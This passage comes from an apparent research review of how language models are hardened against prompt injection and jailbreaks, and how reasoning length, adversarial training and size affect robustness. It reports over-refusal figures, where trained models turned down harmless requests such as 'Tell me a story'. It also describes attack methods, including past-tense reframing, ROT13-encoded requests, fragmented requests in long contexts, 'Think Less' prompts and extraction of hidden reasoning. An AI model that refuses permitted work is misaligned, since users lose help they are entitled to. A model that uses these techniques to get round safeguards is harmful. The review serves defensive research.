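The most detailed company results concern prompt injection. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against such attacks and reported the results in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The team used automated attacks to produce thousands of successful injections, paired them with responses that carried on with the user's request, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. It also used reinforcement learning. To test whether the protection generalized, the team trained on attacks that misuse an email tool and left out attacks that misuse a calendar tool.

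In tests that used only tools absent from the training, a fixed set of injections prepared against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The most effective adaptive attack, which uses a language model to write and refine fluent text, succeeded almost every time against Gemini 2.0. Against Gemini 2.5, it still succeeded 53.6% of the time with the email tool and 94.6% with the calendar tool. The success rate of an attack that searches for strings of random-looking tokens fell from 98.6% to zero with the calendar tool. As in Hu and colleagues' table, protection against odd strings carried over much better than protection against fluent text.

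The team used the same attack algorithms in training and testing, so even the calendar test doesn't measure resistance to unknown attack methods. They write that adversarial training may give some protection against unknown attacks, but that the amount is "unquantifiable". A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information did more against the calendar attack than the training did. With the warning, the attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time on the trained Gemini 2.5.

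OpenAI continuously searches for new attacks on its browser agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to mislead the agent. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack before committing to it. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that work, and in December 2025 it released an agent trained this way to all Atlas users. The attacker found strategies that OpenAI's human testers hadn't found, which is useful if outsiders would have found the same ones. OpenAI gave no success rates and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

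Anthropic also places prompt injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards its models for recognising and refusing them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In a test of browser agents that included Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. About 1% of attacks succeeded, which Anthropic described as a meaningful risk. The share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded could be higher.

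Attack success rates are also low for later models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, released in 2026. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In the browser, the rate was 3.7% for the model alone and zero across 129 scenarios once Anthropic added software that scans incoming text and blocks dangerous actions. Without that software, Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-range model, had a lower rate than Opus 5, at 0.93%.

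These numbers are much better than Google's from 2025, but they come from different tests. They also don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because successive models differ in capability and the rest of their training.

### The cost to ordinary use

Howe and colleagues' classifiers usually kept or improved their accuracy on clean inputs. But a classifier must choose one of two labels, so it can't refuse. For chatbots, the main drawback of adversarial training is over-refusal, or turning down harmless requests.

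Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 refused even "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were also short commands. When asked politely, it would tell a story, but it would also answer harmful requests. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal these refusals because they usually omit chat formatting, and the model refused mainly when that formatting was present.

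Estimates of how much latent adversarial training reduces a model's usefulness vary widely. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama3-8B model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, and that its score on the academic exam MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On XSTest, a set of safe questions designed to catch excessive caution, Hu and colleagues found that latent training lowered Llama3-8B's compliance from 66.0% to 44.4%. Liu and colleagues found that compliance on the same test fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for the slightly newer Llama3.1-8B, and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models and scoring differ, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, but a robustness figure for such a model means little without a demanding test of over-refusal.

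The more robust method in Hu and colleagues' table also made models refuse more often. Compliance on XSTest fell from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama3-8B and from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen2.5-14B, although exam scores barely changed. Developers can use weaker perturbations to reduce refusals, but the model is then easier to attack.

Adversarial training doesn't have to make models refuse more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues' self-play penalised the defender for such refusals, and compliance on XSTest rose slightly for all four of the standard chat models they trained. On other tests, however, Llama3.1-8B complied with 93.6% of harmless requests worded to look like attacks, down from 98.4%, and became less competitive in general helpfulness. Google DeepMind reported no unacceptable loss of ability in Gemini 2.5, which scored as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard when it came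 out, but that comparison doesn't show what the same model would have scored without adversarial training.

Adversarial training is a recurring expense. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, that each model needs its own fine-tuning, which takes substantial compute, expertise and good data. A developer who learns of a new kind of attack after release has to train the model again.

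## Does longer reasoning remove the need to anticipate attacks?

Longer reasoning removes part of the need to anticipate attacks. A reasoning model that is given a clear rule can often resist attacks it wasn't trained against, and it usually resists better when it reasons for longer. Developers must still decide in advance what the rules allow. They must also anticipate new attacks, because attackers can target the reasoning itself.

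### Clear rules and unfamiliar attacks

The best evidence in favour of reasoning comes from a study by Zaremba and colleagues, published by OpenAI in January 2025. They attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much reasoning they requested. They did no adversarial training on the tasks and told the models nothing about the attacks. They increased the reasoning with the same setting that OpenAI used to improve answers to ordinary questions.

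In the arithmetic exercise, the model had to add two numbers, multiply two numbers or solve a harder problem from a mathematics benchmark. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. When the attacker filled the marked span with solved examples, longer runs of examples worked better, but for any fixed length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

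In one transcript, for example, the marked span that the model had to ignore held 22 examples that all ended in 42, and the real question was 66 times 53. The model noticed the pattern and considered answering 42. It then recognized that the examples were inside the marked span, did the multiplication and answered 3,498.

As models reasoned for longer, the attacker's success rate sometimes rose before it fell. For example, when the attacker tried to make a model answer with seven times the correct result, the model had to solve the problem and then multiply, and it couldn't do both with almost no reasoning.

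Soft tokens were a harder test, since the attacker could optimise them with full access to the model. The team sampled the model's reasoning $c$ on a set of training problems $x$, then searched for soft tokens $s$ that made this reasoning, followed by the attacker's answer $\tilde{y}$, as likely as possible:

$$\max_{s}\; \sum_{(x,c)} \log f_\theta\big(c,\tilde{y}\mid x,s\big).$$

They then tried the same soft tokens on new problems. More reasoning helped the model on nearly all the tasks, but with enough unrestricted soft tokens, the attack still succeeded almost every time. Some of these tokens had grown to more than 1,000 times the size of a normal embedding, so the team also tested tokens of normal size. With enough of those, the attack still worked well at the levels of reasoning tested. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* describes the benefit of reasoning as fading when attackers can use gradients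 or images, but argues that inference compute can still help in those cases.

The team also tested a task closer to real use. The model received a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and injected instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". More reasoning cut the attack success rate to zero in most settings, even when the page held several injections. But the team didn't use its adaptive attacker on this task, and fixed attacks tend to make a defence look better than it is.

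To test jailbreaks specifically, the team combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 published jailbreaks. They scored the model on the worst tenth of its answers to each request, as if the attacker already knew which jailbreaks would work best. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But because the jailbreaks came from social media and research papers, the results are weaker evidence about attacks nobody has foreseen.

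People can invent new attacks, so a test with human attackers is more informative. Forty red-teamers tried to make o1-preview violate OpenAI's policies on sexual content, extremist content, illegal acts and self-harm. They attacked it at five levels of requested reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

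| Requested reasoning | Transferred attacks that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but an average of 22.6 attempts isn't many for someone determined. Each average covers only 20 successes, so it is imprecise by about a fifth in either direction if every attempt has the same chance of working. The three middle levels are therefore indistinguishable on this measure, but the gap between the lowest and the highest is probably real. The transfer results may exaggerate the benefit of longer reasoning, because every prompt tried at the lowest level had already worked at a higher one.

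Unlike most adversarial training, longer reasoning made the model more resistant without anyone having to put the attack into a training objective. The same extra reasoning also makes the model better at ordinary tasks instead of making it refuse more. Zaremba and colleagues concluded that more inference compute "could be useful for tackling even unforeseen attacks". That seems right for clear rules, at least against an attacker with fixed resources. An attacker who can add more examples, attempts or soft tokens can reverse some of the improvement.

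### What the model needs before it can reason well

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. The model can separate the parts of its input, so that it can tell data from instructions and knows which instructions take priority.
2. A specification exists that settles what the model may do and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows the specification, either from the prompt or from training.
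4. The model can apply the specification to cases unlike those in its training.

Their experiments show that reasoning helps a model apply a specification to unfamiliar cases, but not that it supplies the other three conditions. The team compares the specification to the law and the model to a judge. More time to think may help the model make fewer mistakes, as it may help a judge, but someone else still has to write the specification.

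The arithmetic exercise provides nearly everything else that the judge needs, because the prompt states the rule and marks exactly where the attacker's text begins and ends. Howe and colleagues' classifiers lost their protection when the attack text moved to an unexpected place, a difficulty that these markers remove. The web-page task gives the model less help, because the injected instructions are on the same page as the information the model needs.

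Requests for harmful information are harder because the rules are less clear. The model refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught. The team then put the question in the past tense, asking how people had plagiarised without detection in previous years. This time the model described copying text without attribution and rewording it without citation, and presented the list as a guide to preventing plagiarism. An automatic grader counted the answer as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

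Longer reasoning seems unlikely to resolve that disagreement. "Do not help with plagiarism" doesn't specify whether a general description counts as help, so a careful model could reasonably answer or refuse. A more precise rule might allow descriptions of common methods but forbid advice on getting past a particular detection tool. To write that rule, a developer would have to foresee the distinction between the two kinds of answer, but not that someone would ask in the past tense.

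When the attacker added a long run of examples, the attack succeeded up to 25% of the time with past-tense requests, compared with less than 5% with the original wording, and more reasoning gave no clear protection. After reading the answers, Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity.

Their adaptive attacker exploited the same ambiguity more deliberately. It usually removed the harmful purpose from a request early on. For example, it turned a question about hiding dangerous plans into a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

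Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the grader and the model's policies rather than a lack of robustness. That is a fair defence of the model, which may have followed its policies, but a person with bad intentions can still use the answer to cause harm. Longer reasoning can't reliably reveal an intention that the attacker has left out of the prompt.

This also explains why reasoning helped against the 35 published jailbreaks but not against the adaptive attacker, even though both started from forbidden requests. A model that thinks carefully can often recognize a forbidden request even when it is disguised. The adaptive attacker could replace the request with one that the rules permit, so the model had no forbidden request to recognize. With reasoning, developers need fewer guesses about the form of an attack, but they still have to work out which information is dangerous and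 in what context.

### Teaching a model its rules

The arithmetic prompt stated the rule to follow, but the jailbreak tests relied on what o1-preview and o1-mini had learned about OpenAI's policies in safety training. The models therefore had some preparation, even though they had no adversarial training on the tested tasks.

OpenAI prepares its reasoning models using a method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall written rules and reason about them before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) identifies two weaknesses in earlier safety training. Models had to respond at once, even to difficult requests. They also had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples, because developers used the written rules to produce the labels but never taught the model the text. Deliberative alignment has four steps:

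1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model a set of prompts together with the rules for the relevant category of harm, and collects the model's reasoning and answers. A second model, which can also see the rules, filters out the poor ones.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples. The model then has to learn the content of the rules as well as how to use them.
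4. It applies reinforcement learning, with the second model scoring answers against the rules.

No person has to write the model answers, although people still write the rules and decide which categories of harm they cover.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request in ROT13, a code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The user wanted a payment method that the police couldn't trace, and told the model to answer without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, identified the aim of avoiding the police, checked the policy and refused. The request is similar to the Base64 attack that had worked on the earlier models Wei and colleagues tested.

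o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it also did better at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. OpenAI reports strong generalization to safety problems outside the training distribution as well. The comparison between models can't show how much of the improvement came from the written rules, since o1 also differed from the others in its reasoning ability and the rest of its training.

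*Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety Alignment* looks more closely at why reasoning about rules might help with unfamiliar attacks. It took models that had only learned to refuse, drew $N$ answers to each attack and kept the best. Performance on unfamiliar attacks improved significantly as $N$ grew, so the models often had the knowledge they needed to refuse but didn't use it consistently. This matches Zaremba and colleagues' account, in which the difficulty is applying the rules.

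A later version of the same work, *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, trained models to reason through each request using written guidelines, which significantly improved their resistance to unfamiliar attacks. According to the paper, examples of refusals don't fully specify why a model should refuse, so it can fit them by relying on superficial features of the prompts, which may be missing from the next attack. Guidelines specify which considerations should lead to the refusal.

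Training a model to copy another model's refusals can even make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained three open models on o1-mini's refusals of jailbreak prompts in many languages. On a different multilingual test, the jailbreak success rate rose for all three, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing refusals of borderline requests from the training data made the increase smaller and sometimes reversed it. The experiment didn't compare this training with training on o1-mini's reasoning, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would have prevented the problem.

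BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* suggests that a model trained to reason about safety only in English may do worse when a prompt leads it to reason in another language. The author offers this as an interpretation of the results, not a proof. If it's right, developers would have to anticipate which languages their models will reason in, but still not the particular attacks.

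Developers can also supply rules at inference time. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) gave models two sets of rules for particular situations, one about behaviour and one about safety, and had them reason through both in three steps. The unmodified model, which didn't explicitly reason about either set, did worst. Using one step alone improved performance only slightly, and leaving out any of the three reduced it. So what a model reasons about seems to matter, as well as how much it reasons.

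A model trained to reason about its rules can still show unsafe behaviour learned in earlier training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained open models this way and traced some of their remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model, the version before safety training.

More recently, OpenAI has tried training models in generally beneficial traits instead of particular rules. It reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on such traits improved behaviour in situations outside the training data and made models harder to steer towards harm with adversarial prompts or further fine-tuning. This training could help where nobody has written a suitable rule, but being harder to steer doesn't mean a model is safe against a persistent attacker.

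### Attacks on the reasoning itself

The early results for deliberative alignment were limited because the tests used jailbreaks designed for models without it, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment*. He thought the method worked well for enforcing a content policy, but he expected attackers to develop new jailbreaks aimed at o1's reasoning.

There were already signs that a model could correctly decide to refuse a request and still comply later. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI* describes an attack on the more powerful o1 pro by Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker. The model considered its guidelines and rejected a request for an erotic story, but wrote the story when Pliny pushed it further.

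Zaremba and colleagues also found two weaknesses. The first is that an attacker can persuade the model to reason less than it should, an attack they call "Think Less". Their red-teamers found a prompt that did this, and the team combined it with 64 examples of the wrong behaviour. The combination worked better than ordinary examples alone, especially against o1-mini, whose reasoning it shortened more than o1-preview's. A developer can watch for answers with unusually little reasoning, but has to know to look for them.

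The team calls the other weakness "nerd sniping", after distracting a clever person with an irresistible puzzle. They compared attacks that produced the longest 5% of reasoning with attacks that produced a typical amount at the same requested level of reasoning effort. At every level except the lowest, the attacks that produced unusually long reasoning succeeded more often on average. The model often seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops.

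A developer therefore can't treat a long chain of reasoning as evidence that the model reasoned carefully about the rules. The adaptive attacker sometimes found on its own that it could distract the model by filling its reasoning with matters unrelated to the policy. The extra length didn't necessarily cause the failures, since a confusing attack might both lengthen the reasoning and lead to a wrong answer. These failures are also consistent with the finding that a higher reasoning setting makes the model safer on average.

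Researchers have since built many attacks specifically for reasoning models. Some present a harmful goal as a series of legitimate-looking steps in a larger problem, so that the model helps the attacker by working through it. In tests on unprotected reasoning models, *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) found that such attacks often had success rates close to 100%, and CoT-Hijacking and SEAL reached 100%. One existing defence reduced the success rate of another attack, Mousetrap, to 1%, but CoT-Hijacking still succeeded against it 85% of the time.

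Those figures look very different from the near-zero success rates in the arithmetic exercise. The exercise's clear rules account for part of the difference, but attackers in the newer tests also tried to exploit the model's reasoning. A defence that stops one such attack but misses the next still requires developers to anticipate attacks, as does adversarial training against a list of known jailbreaks.

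Once an attack succeeds, the attacker can use the model's reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced Claude models' performance much more on reasoning-heavy tasks than on tasks that mainly need recall. This loss gives developers some protection, but it shrinks as models become more capable.

### When attackers can read the reasoning

OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini from users. People who run an open model can read all of its reasoning, and some commercial services show it too. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested whether longer reasoning still improves robustness when an attacker can see the reasoning.

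They used 12 open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, from families including DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi. They controlled the length of the reasoning with a method called budget forcing, setting limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reaches its limit, the software ends the reasoning and adds "Final Answer:". If the model stops early, the software adds "Wait," to make it continue.

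With the reasoning hidden, the open models behaved much like OpenAI's. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions at the shortest reasoning limit and about 75% at the longest. It also resisted more attempts to extract a secret from its instructions, rising from about 60% to 80%. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to prompts that stated the rule explicitly, such as an order not to follow other instructions in the data.

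Longer reasoning made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning limit. Wu and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is the reason, as in the OpenAI study. Another possibility is that the models had learned too little about what to refuse.

The results reversed when the team judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, counting any unsafe material in it as a failure. For prompt injection, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to less than 20% at 16,000. In the secret-extraction test it fell by roughly 60%, and on harmful requests the models' robustness fell by between 20% and 40%.

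There is a simple mathematical reason to expect some decline. Let $\mathcal{E}_L$ be the event that at least one unsafe token appears in the first $L$ tokens of reasoning. Adding tokens can't undo an earlier leak, so the probability of $\mathcal{E}_L$ can only stay the same or rise with $L$. If every token also has at least a probability $p_*$ of being unsafe, whatever came before it, then

$$\Pr[\mathcal{E}_L]\;\ge\;1-(1-p_*)^L.$$

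If $p_*$ is one in 10,000, the probability of a leak is at least about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. Real reasoning may not follow this pattern, because the risk may fall to almost zero once a model has decided to refuse. The formula gives a reason why longer reasoning can be dangerous, but measuring the danger requires experiments.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that how much a leak matters depends on what the attacker wants. A prompt injection is usually meant to change the model's output or actions, so there may be little harm if the model works through the injected instruction and then ignores it. But an attacker who wants a password succeeds as soon as it appears in the visible reasoning, and instructions for causing harm are just as usable there as in the answer. The reversal is therefore most worrying for secrets and dangerous information.

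Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem if the model can act before it finishes thinking, because recognising an attack later doesn't undo a harmful action. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside software while reasoning. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87%. These models had no built-in ability to do this, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial systems.

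Attackers may also be able to extract reasoning that a company tries to hide. Wu and colleagues cite a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan in which people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. Each model did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The success rate was low, but one success can be enough to expose a secret. Attacks written specifically to draw unsafe material into the reasoning could also do more damage than Wu and colleagues measured, because they tested only simple attacks.

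## Do the three levers replace one another or build on one another?

In experiments with images, adversarial training and inference compute have mostly built on each other. A model gained more from extra computation if its developers had first trained it on attacks. Increasing model size hasn't reliably replaced either. For text jailbreaks, nobody seems to have published an experiment that would settle the question.

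The work on images started from a result that didn't fit the rest of OpenAI's study. Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 with vision on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with small alterations that make models misname the object. Other researchers had computed the alterations with gradients from stand-in models and tuned them to fool Google's Bard rather than o1, so the attack was fairly weak. More reasoning still only lowered its success rate from 46% to 39%, where it levelled off, while the success rates of many text attacks fell towards zero.

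Zaremba and colleagues described the image result as a consistent improvement, which is true but may overstate the gain in robustness. They counted every wrong answer as a successful attack, and more reasoning also made the model more accurate on the unaltered photographs. Some of the seven-point improvement may therefore come from the model making fewer ordinary mistakes.

### Reasoning about an image the model can't read

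*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, by McDonald, Lei and colleagues, offers an explanation called the "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis", which holds that extra inference compute helps more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. Reasoning protects a model by helping it follow a rule, such as "ignore the text between these marks", but the model has to understand the attacked input before it can apply the rule. Adversarial training makes the parts of such inputs familiar, and a model can often understand a new combination of familiar parts (researchers call this compositional generalization).

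To test this, the team needed models that differed in adversarial training and little else. They used three relatives of LLaVA-v1.5, an open model that answers questions about images:

- LLaVA-v1.5 itself, which had no adversarial training
- FARE-LLaVA, which has the same design but an image encoder (the part that turns pixels into numbers for the language model) that its developers briefly fine-tuned on attacked images
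- Delta2-LLaVA, whose developers used attacked images throughout, both in pretraining the encoder and in teaching the model to follow instructions about images

On four standard tests with attacked images, the three models scored 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5 on average.

One demonstration tested reasoning separately from vision. Each vision model described the Attack-Bard pictures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had to name the object from the description alone, with either little or much reasoning. One picture showed an American coot, a black waterbird. LLaVA described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. Delta2 described a black bird, possibly a duck, and from that description Claude named the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with more. Over the whole set, extra reasoning didn't help at all when the descriptions came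 from LLaVA. However, Claude had only the descriptions to work from, while a reasoning model with its own vision can look at the picture again.

The claim that two levers build on one another can be stated exactly. Let $R(a,c)$ be the robustness of a model with adversarial training $a$ and inference compute $c$. For more training $a_1>a_0$ and more compute $c_1>c_0$, the levers build on one another if

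$$R(a_1,c_1)-R(a_1,c_0)\;>\;R(a_0,c_1)-R(a_0,c_0).$$

Adversarial training and compute build on one another only if the adversarially trained model's lead over the other model grows as both get more compute. If the lead shrinks, the two levers partly replace one another.

### Repeating the rule under attack

In the main experiment, the attacker could see the model's weights. The model had to give a one-word answer, such as the shape of a football in a photograph, and the attacker altered the pixels to make it answer "Cube". As a defence, the prompt included an instruction to trust the text over the image if they conflicted, followed by the sentence "A round soccer ball sits in the grass." The team repeated that sentence up to five times to add inference compute.

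The attack was projected gradient descent. At each step it changes the pixels to make the attacker's word more likely, then trims any change that exceeds a fixed budget. The larger budget let each pixel move by up to 64 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, which is easy to see. The team counted the steps until the model gave the attacker's answer, stopping at 100, and averaged the counts over four images and three properties (colour, shape and texture).

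| Model | Adversarial training | No rule | Rule, sentence once | Rule, sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 steps | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The attacker needed about 38 more steps against Delta2 and about one more against LLaVA. Delta2 started higher, but its gain was also proportionally larger, with the attacker's work growing by a factor of 2.5 compared with 1.2 for LLaVA. However, two thirds of Delta2's gain came from stating the rule once. Repeating the sentence four more times, the part that resembles scaling up compute, added about 12 steps, and the averages have standard errors of 8 to 10 steps.

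Successful attacks on LLaVA added what looks like noise and left the ball round, while those on Delta2 had to make the ball look like a cube. The cube had to be more convincing when the prompt contained the rule, but an attacker with a large enough budget could still succeed.

The hypothesis also implies that a weaker attack, which stays closer to ordinary images, should let less robust models benefit. With the attack budget cut to 16 levels, FARE-LLaVA's average rose from 18.8 steps with no rule to 27.2 with the rule repeated five times. LLaVA still gained almost nothing (5.7 to 7.0), and Delta2 withstood all 100 steps even without the rule. In a second run with slightly different wording, FARE-LLaVA rose from 17.8 steps to 33.0 when the rule appeared once, then stayed at about that level with more repetitions. This suggests that the rule clearly helped a lightly trained model, but that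 repeating it may not have helped further.

To test whether any extra text would have had the same effect, the team replaced the sentence with random tokens and attacked one of the images again. Delta2's step count rose from 15.5 to between 18 and 37.5, with no steady trend, so meaningless text helped somewhat, but less than the real sentence did.

Another experiment shows how narrow the benefit can be. The team wrote an insulting refusal into a picture, gave the model a rule to describe only the parts that weren't text, and let the attacker alter the pixels to make the model repeat the insult. They also wrote the opening of the model's answer, an innocent description, so that the model could obey the rule by stopping there. With this opening, the rule made Delta2 much less likely to repeat the insult, but it made no real difference to FARE-LLaVA and didn't stop the attack on LLaVA. Without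 the opening, the rule did little for any of the three models. Developers can't normally supply a correct opening because they don't know in advance what users will ask.

### From repeated sentences to real reasoning

Repeating a sentence in the prompt makes the model process more tokens, but the model doesn't work anything out or check its answer. The team therefore went back to Attack-Bard to test chain of thought, the simplest form of written reasoning. In the low-compute condition, a model gave only the number of the label it chose. In the high-compute condition, it first described the image in up to 500 tokens. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better.

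| Model | Unaltered: direct answer | Unaltered: chain of thought | Attacked: direct answer | Attacked: chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The adversarially trained models gained as much from chain of thought on attacked images as on unaltered ones, while LLaVA gained only about half as much. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the adversarially trained models improved significantly on attacked images, but this depends on their strict 1% threshold. LLaVA's improvement would also be significant at the usual 5%, and the gap between its gain and Delta2's is only 4.5 points, or nine photographs out of 200. The pattern fits the hypothesis,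 but this table alone doesn't establish it.

The closest match to OpenAI's experiment used InternVL 3.5, a vision model built on OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. Researchers forced it to reason for a set number of tokens, up to the thousands, before it picked one of 163 labels. They ran every test 30 times because results from 200 images are noisy. More reasoning improved the original model's accuracy little. The researchers then fine-tuned only the image encoder on attacked images, using a single machine with four processors. After that, the same extra reasoning improved accuracy significantly. In one example, both versions had to identify a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The snout came up 28 times in the fine-tuned model's reasoning but only four times in the original's, which concluded that there was no snout and gave the wrong answer.

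This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the same reasoning model appears with and without the training. However, models trained to put resisting attacks ahead of accuracy on ordinary images were already more robust with a single token of reasoning, and they gained less from thinking longer. The team suggests that the training had already provided most of the robustness that reasoning could have added. So adversarial training and reasoning can also replace one another. Reasoning adds little without adversarial training, because the model can't read the image, and it may also add little after a great deal of such training, because few fixable errors remain.

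The team inferred how close an attacked image was to a model's training data from the amount of adversarial training and the attacker's budget, rather than measuring it directly. Until someone measures closeness separately, it is hard to distinguish their hypothesis from the simpler one that reasoning helps whenever the encoder passes on enough of the image.

### Can size stand in for adversarial training?

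The results for the two large models in the table suggest that size can't replace adversarial training, at least for images. Neither model had adversarial training, and the attack lowered accuracy by 44 points for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 36.5 points for the 90-billion-parameter Llama model. The adversarially trained Delta2 lost nothing. Size also wasn't enough to make reasoning help much, since chain of thought raised accuracy on attacked images by only half a point for the Llama model and five points for the Qwen model.

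The comparison isn't perfectly fair. The large models had to choose among 1,000 labels and the small ones among 30, because the team wanted similar scores on unaltered images. The models also come from different developers. But the difference in labels doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed only on the attacked versions of the same photographs.

In text, too, size has been a poor substitute for training. *HarmBench* (2024) found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but large differences between families. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of different sizes on safe reasoning that they had generated themselves. Before this training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly worse for harmfulness than the 14-billion one (19.7 against 17.4, where lower is safer). Afterwards, they scored 5.6 and 3.0 respectively.

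Size may still make adversarial training more efficient. Howe and colleagues found that larger text classifiers learn to resist an attack from fewer examples. Nobody has tested whether a large vision model with Delta2's training would also gain more from reasoning. McDonald and colleagues, who mostly tested small models, suggest testing this next. They don't recommend adversarial training for every model, because it can reduce performance on ordinary inputs.

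### Size and reasoning effort together

More reasoning can make up for smaller size on some ordinary tasks but not others. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and each has three settings for reasoning effort. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the small model at high effort scored 91.7% on a 2025 mathematics contest, while the large one at low effort scored 50.4%. On a test of health advice, the small model scored 42.5% at high effort, below the large model's 53.0% at low effort.

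Reasoning effort has mattered much more than model size for resisting attacks in this model family. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) split harmful requests into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole request, and scattered them through up to 64,000 tokens of old books. The model was then asked to describe "the complete procedure", so it had to piece the request together before it could recognise what it was being asked.

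With 64,000 tokens of text, the attack succeeded against gpt-oss-120b 88% of the time at low effort, 60% at medium and 37% at high. With the fragments alone, the rates were 28%, 9% and 8%. Against the smaller model, tested at 16,000 tokens, the success rate fell from 93% at low effort to 24% at high. That model's written reasoning suggests that the rate fell because it less often assembled the request without noticing that it was harmful. This happened in 73% of answers at low effort and 13% at high.

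Size made a smaller and less consistent difference. On 520 requests from one benchmark, at the default effort and the longest text, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against the 20-billion-parameter model and 54% against the 120-billion one. On 100 requests from another benchmark, it succeeded 41% of the time against the smaller model and 31% against the larger. Fu and colleagues didn't report every combination of size and effort, so we can't tell from their results whether each extra token of reasoning protects a larger model more. Their success rates are also on the low side, because they counted an answer as safe if it contained prohibited material but didn't fully meet the request.

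Results for Qwen3, whose thinking mode can be switched off, are less encouraging. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three sizes on 2,000 harmful prompts from a jailbreak collection. Without thinking, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 35.4% of the time and the 32-billion one 30.9%. With thinking, both rose to about 41%, which wiped out the larger model's small advantage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found increases of 1.7 to 9.1 points at four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, although the increase for the largest could be chance. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest model and the 235-billion one riskier but, in contrast to the other two papers, made mid-sized models safer.

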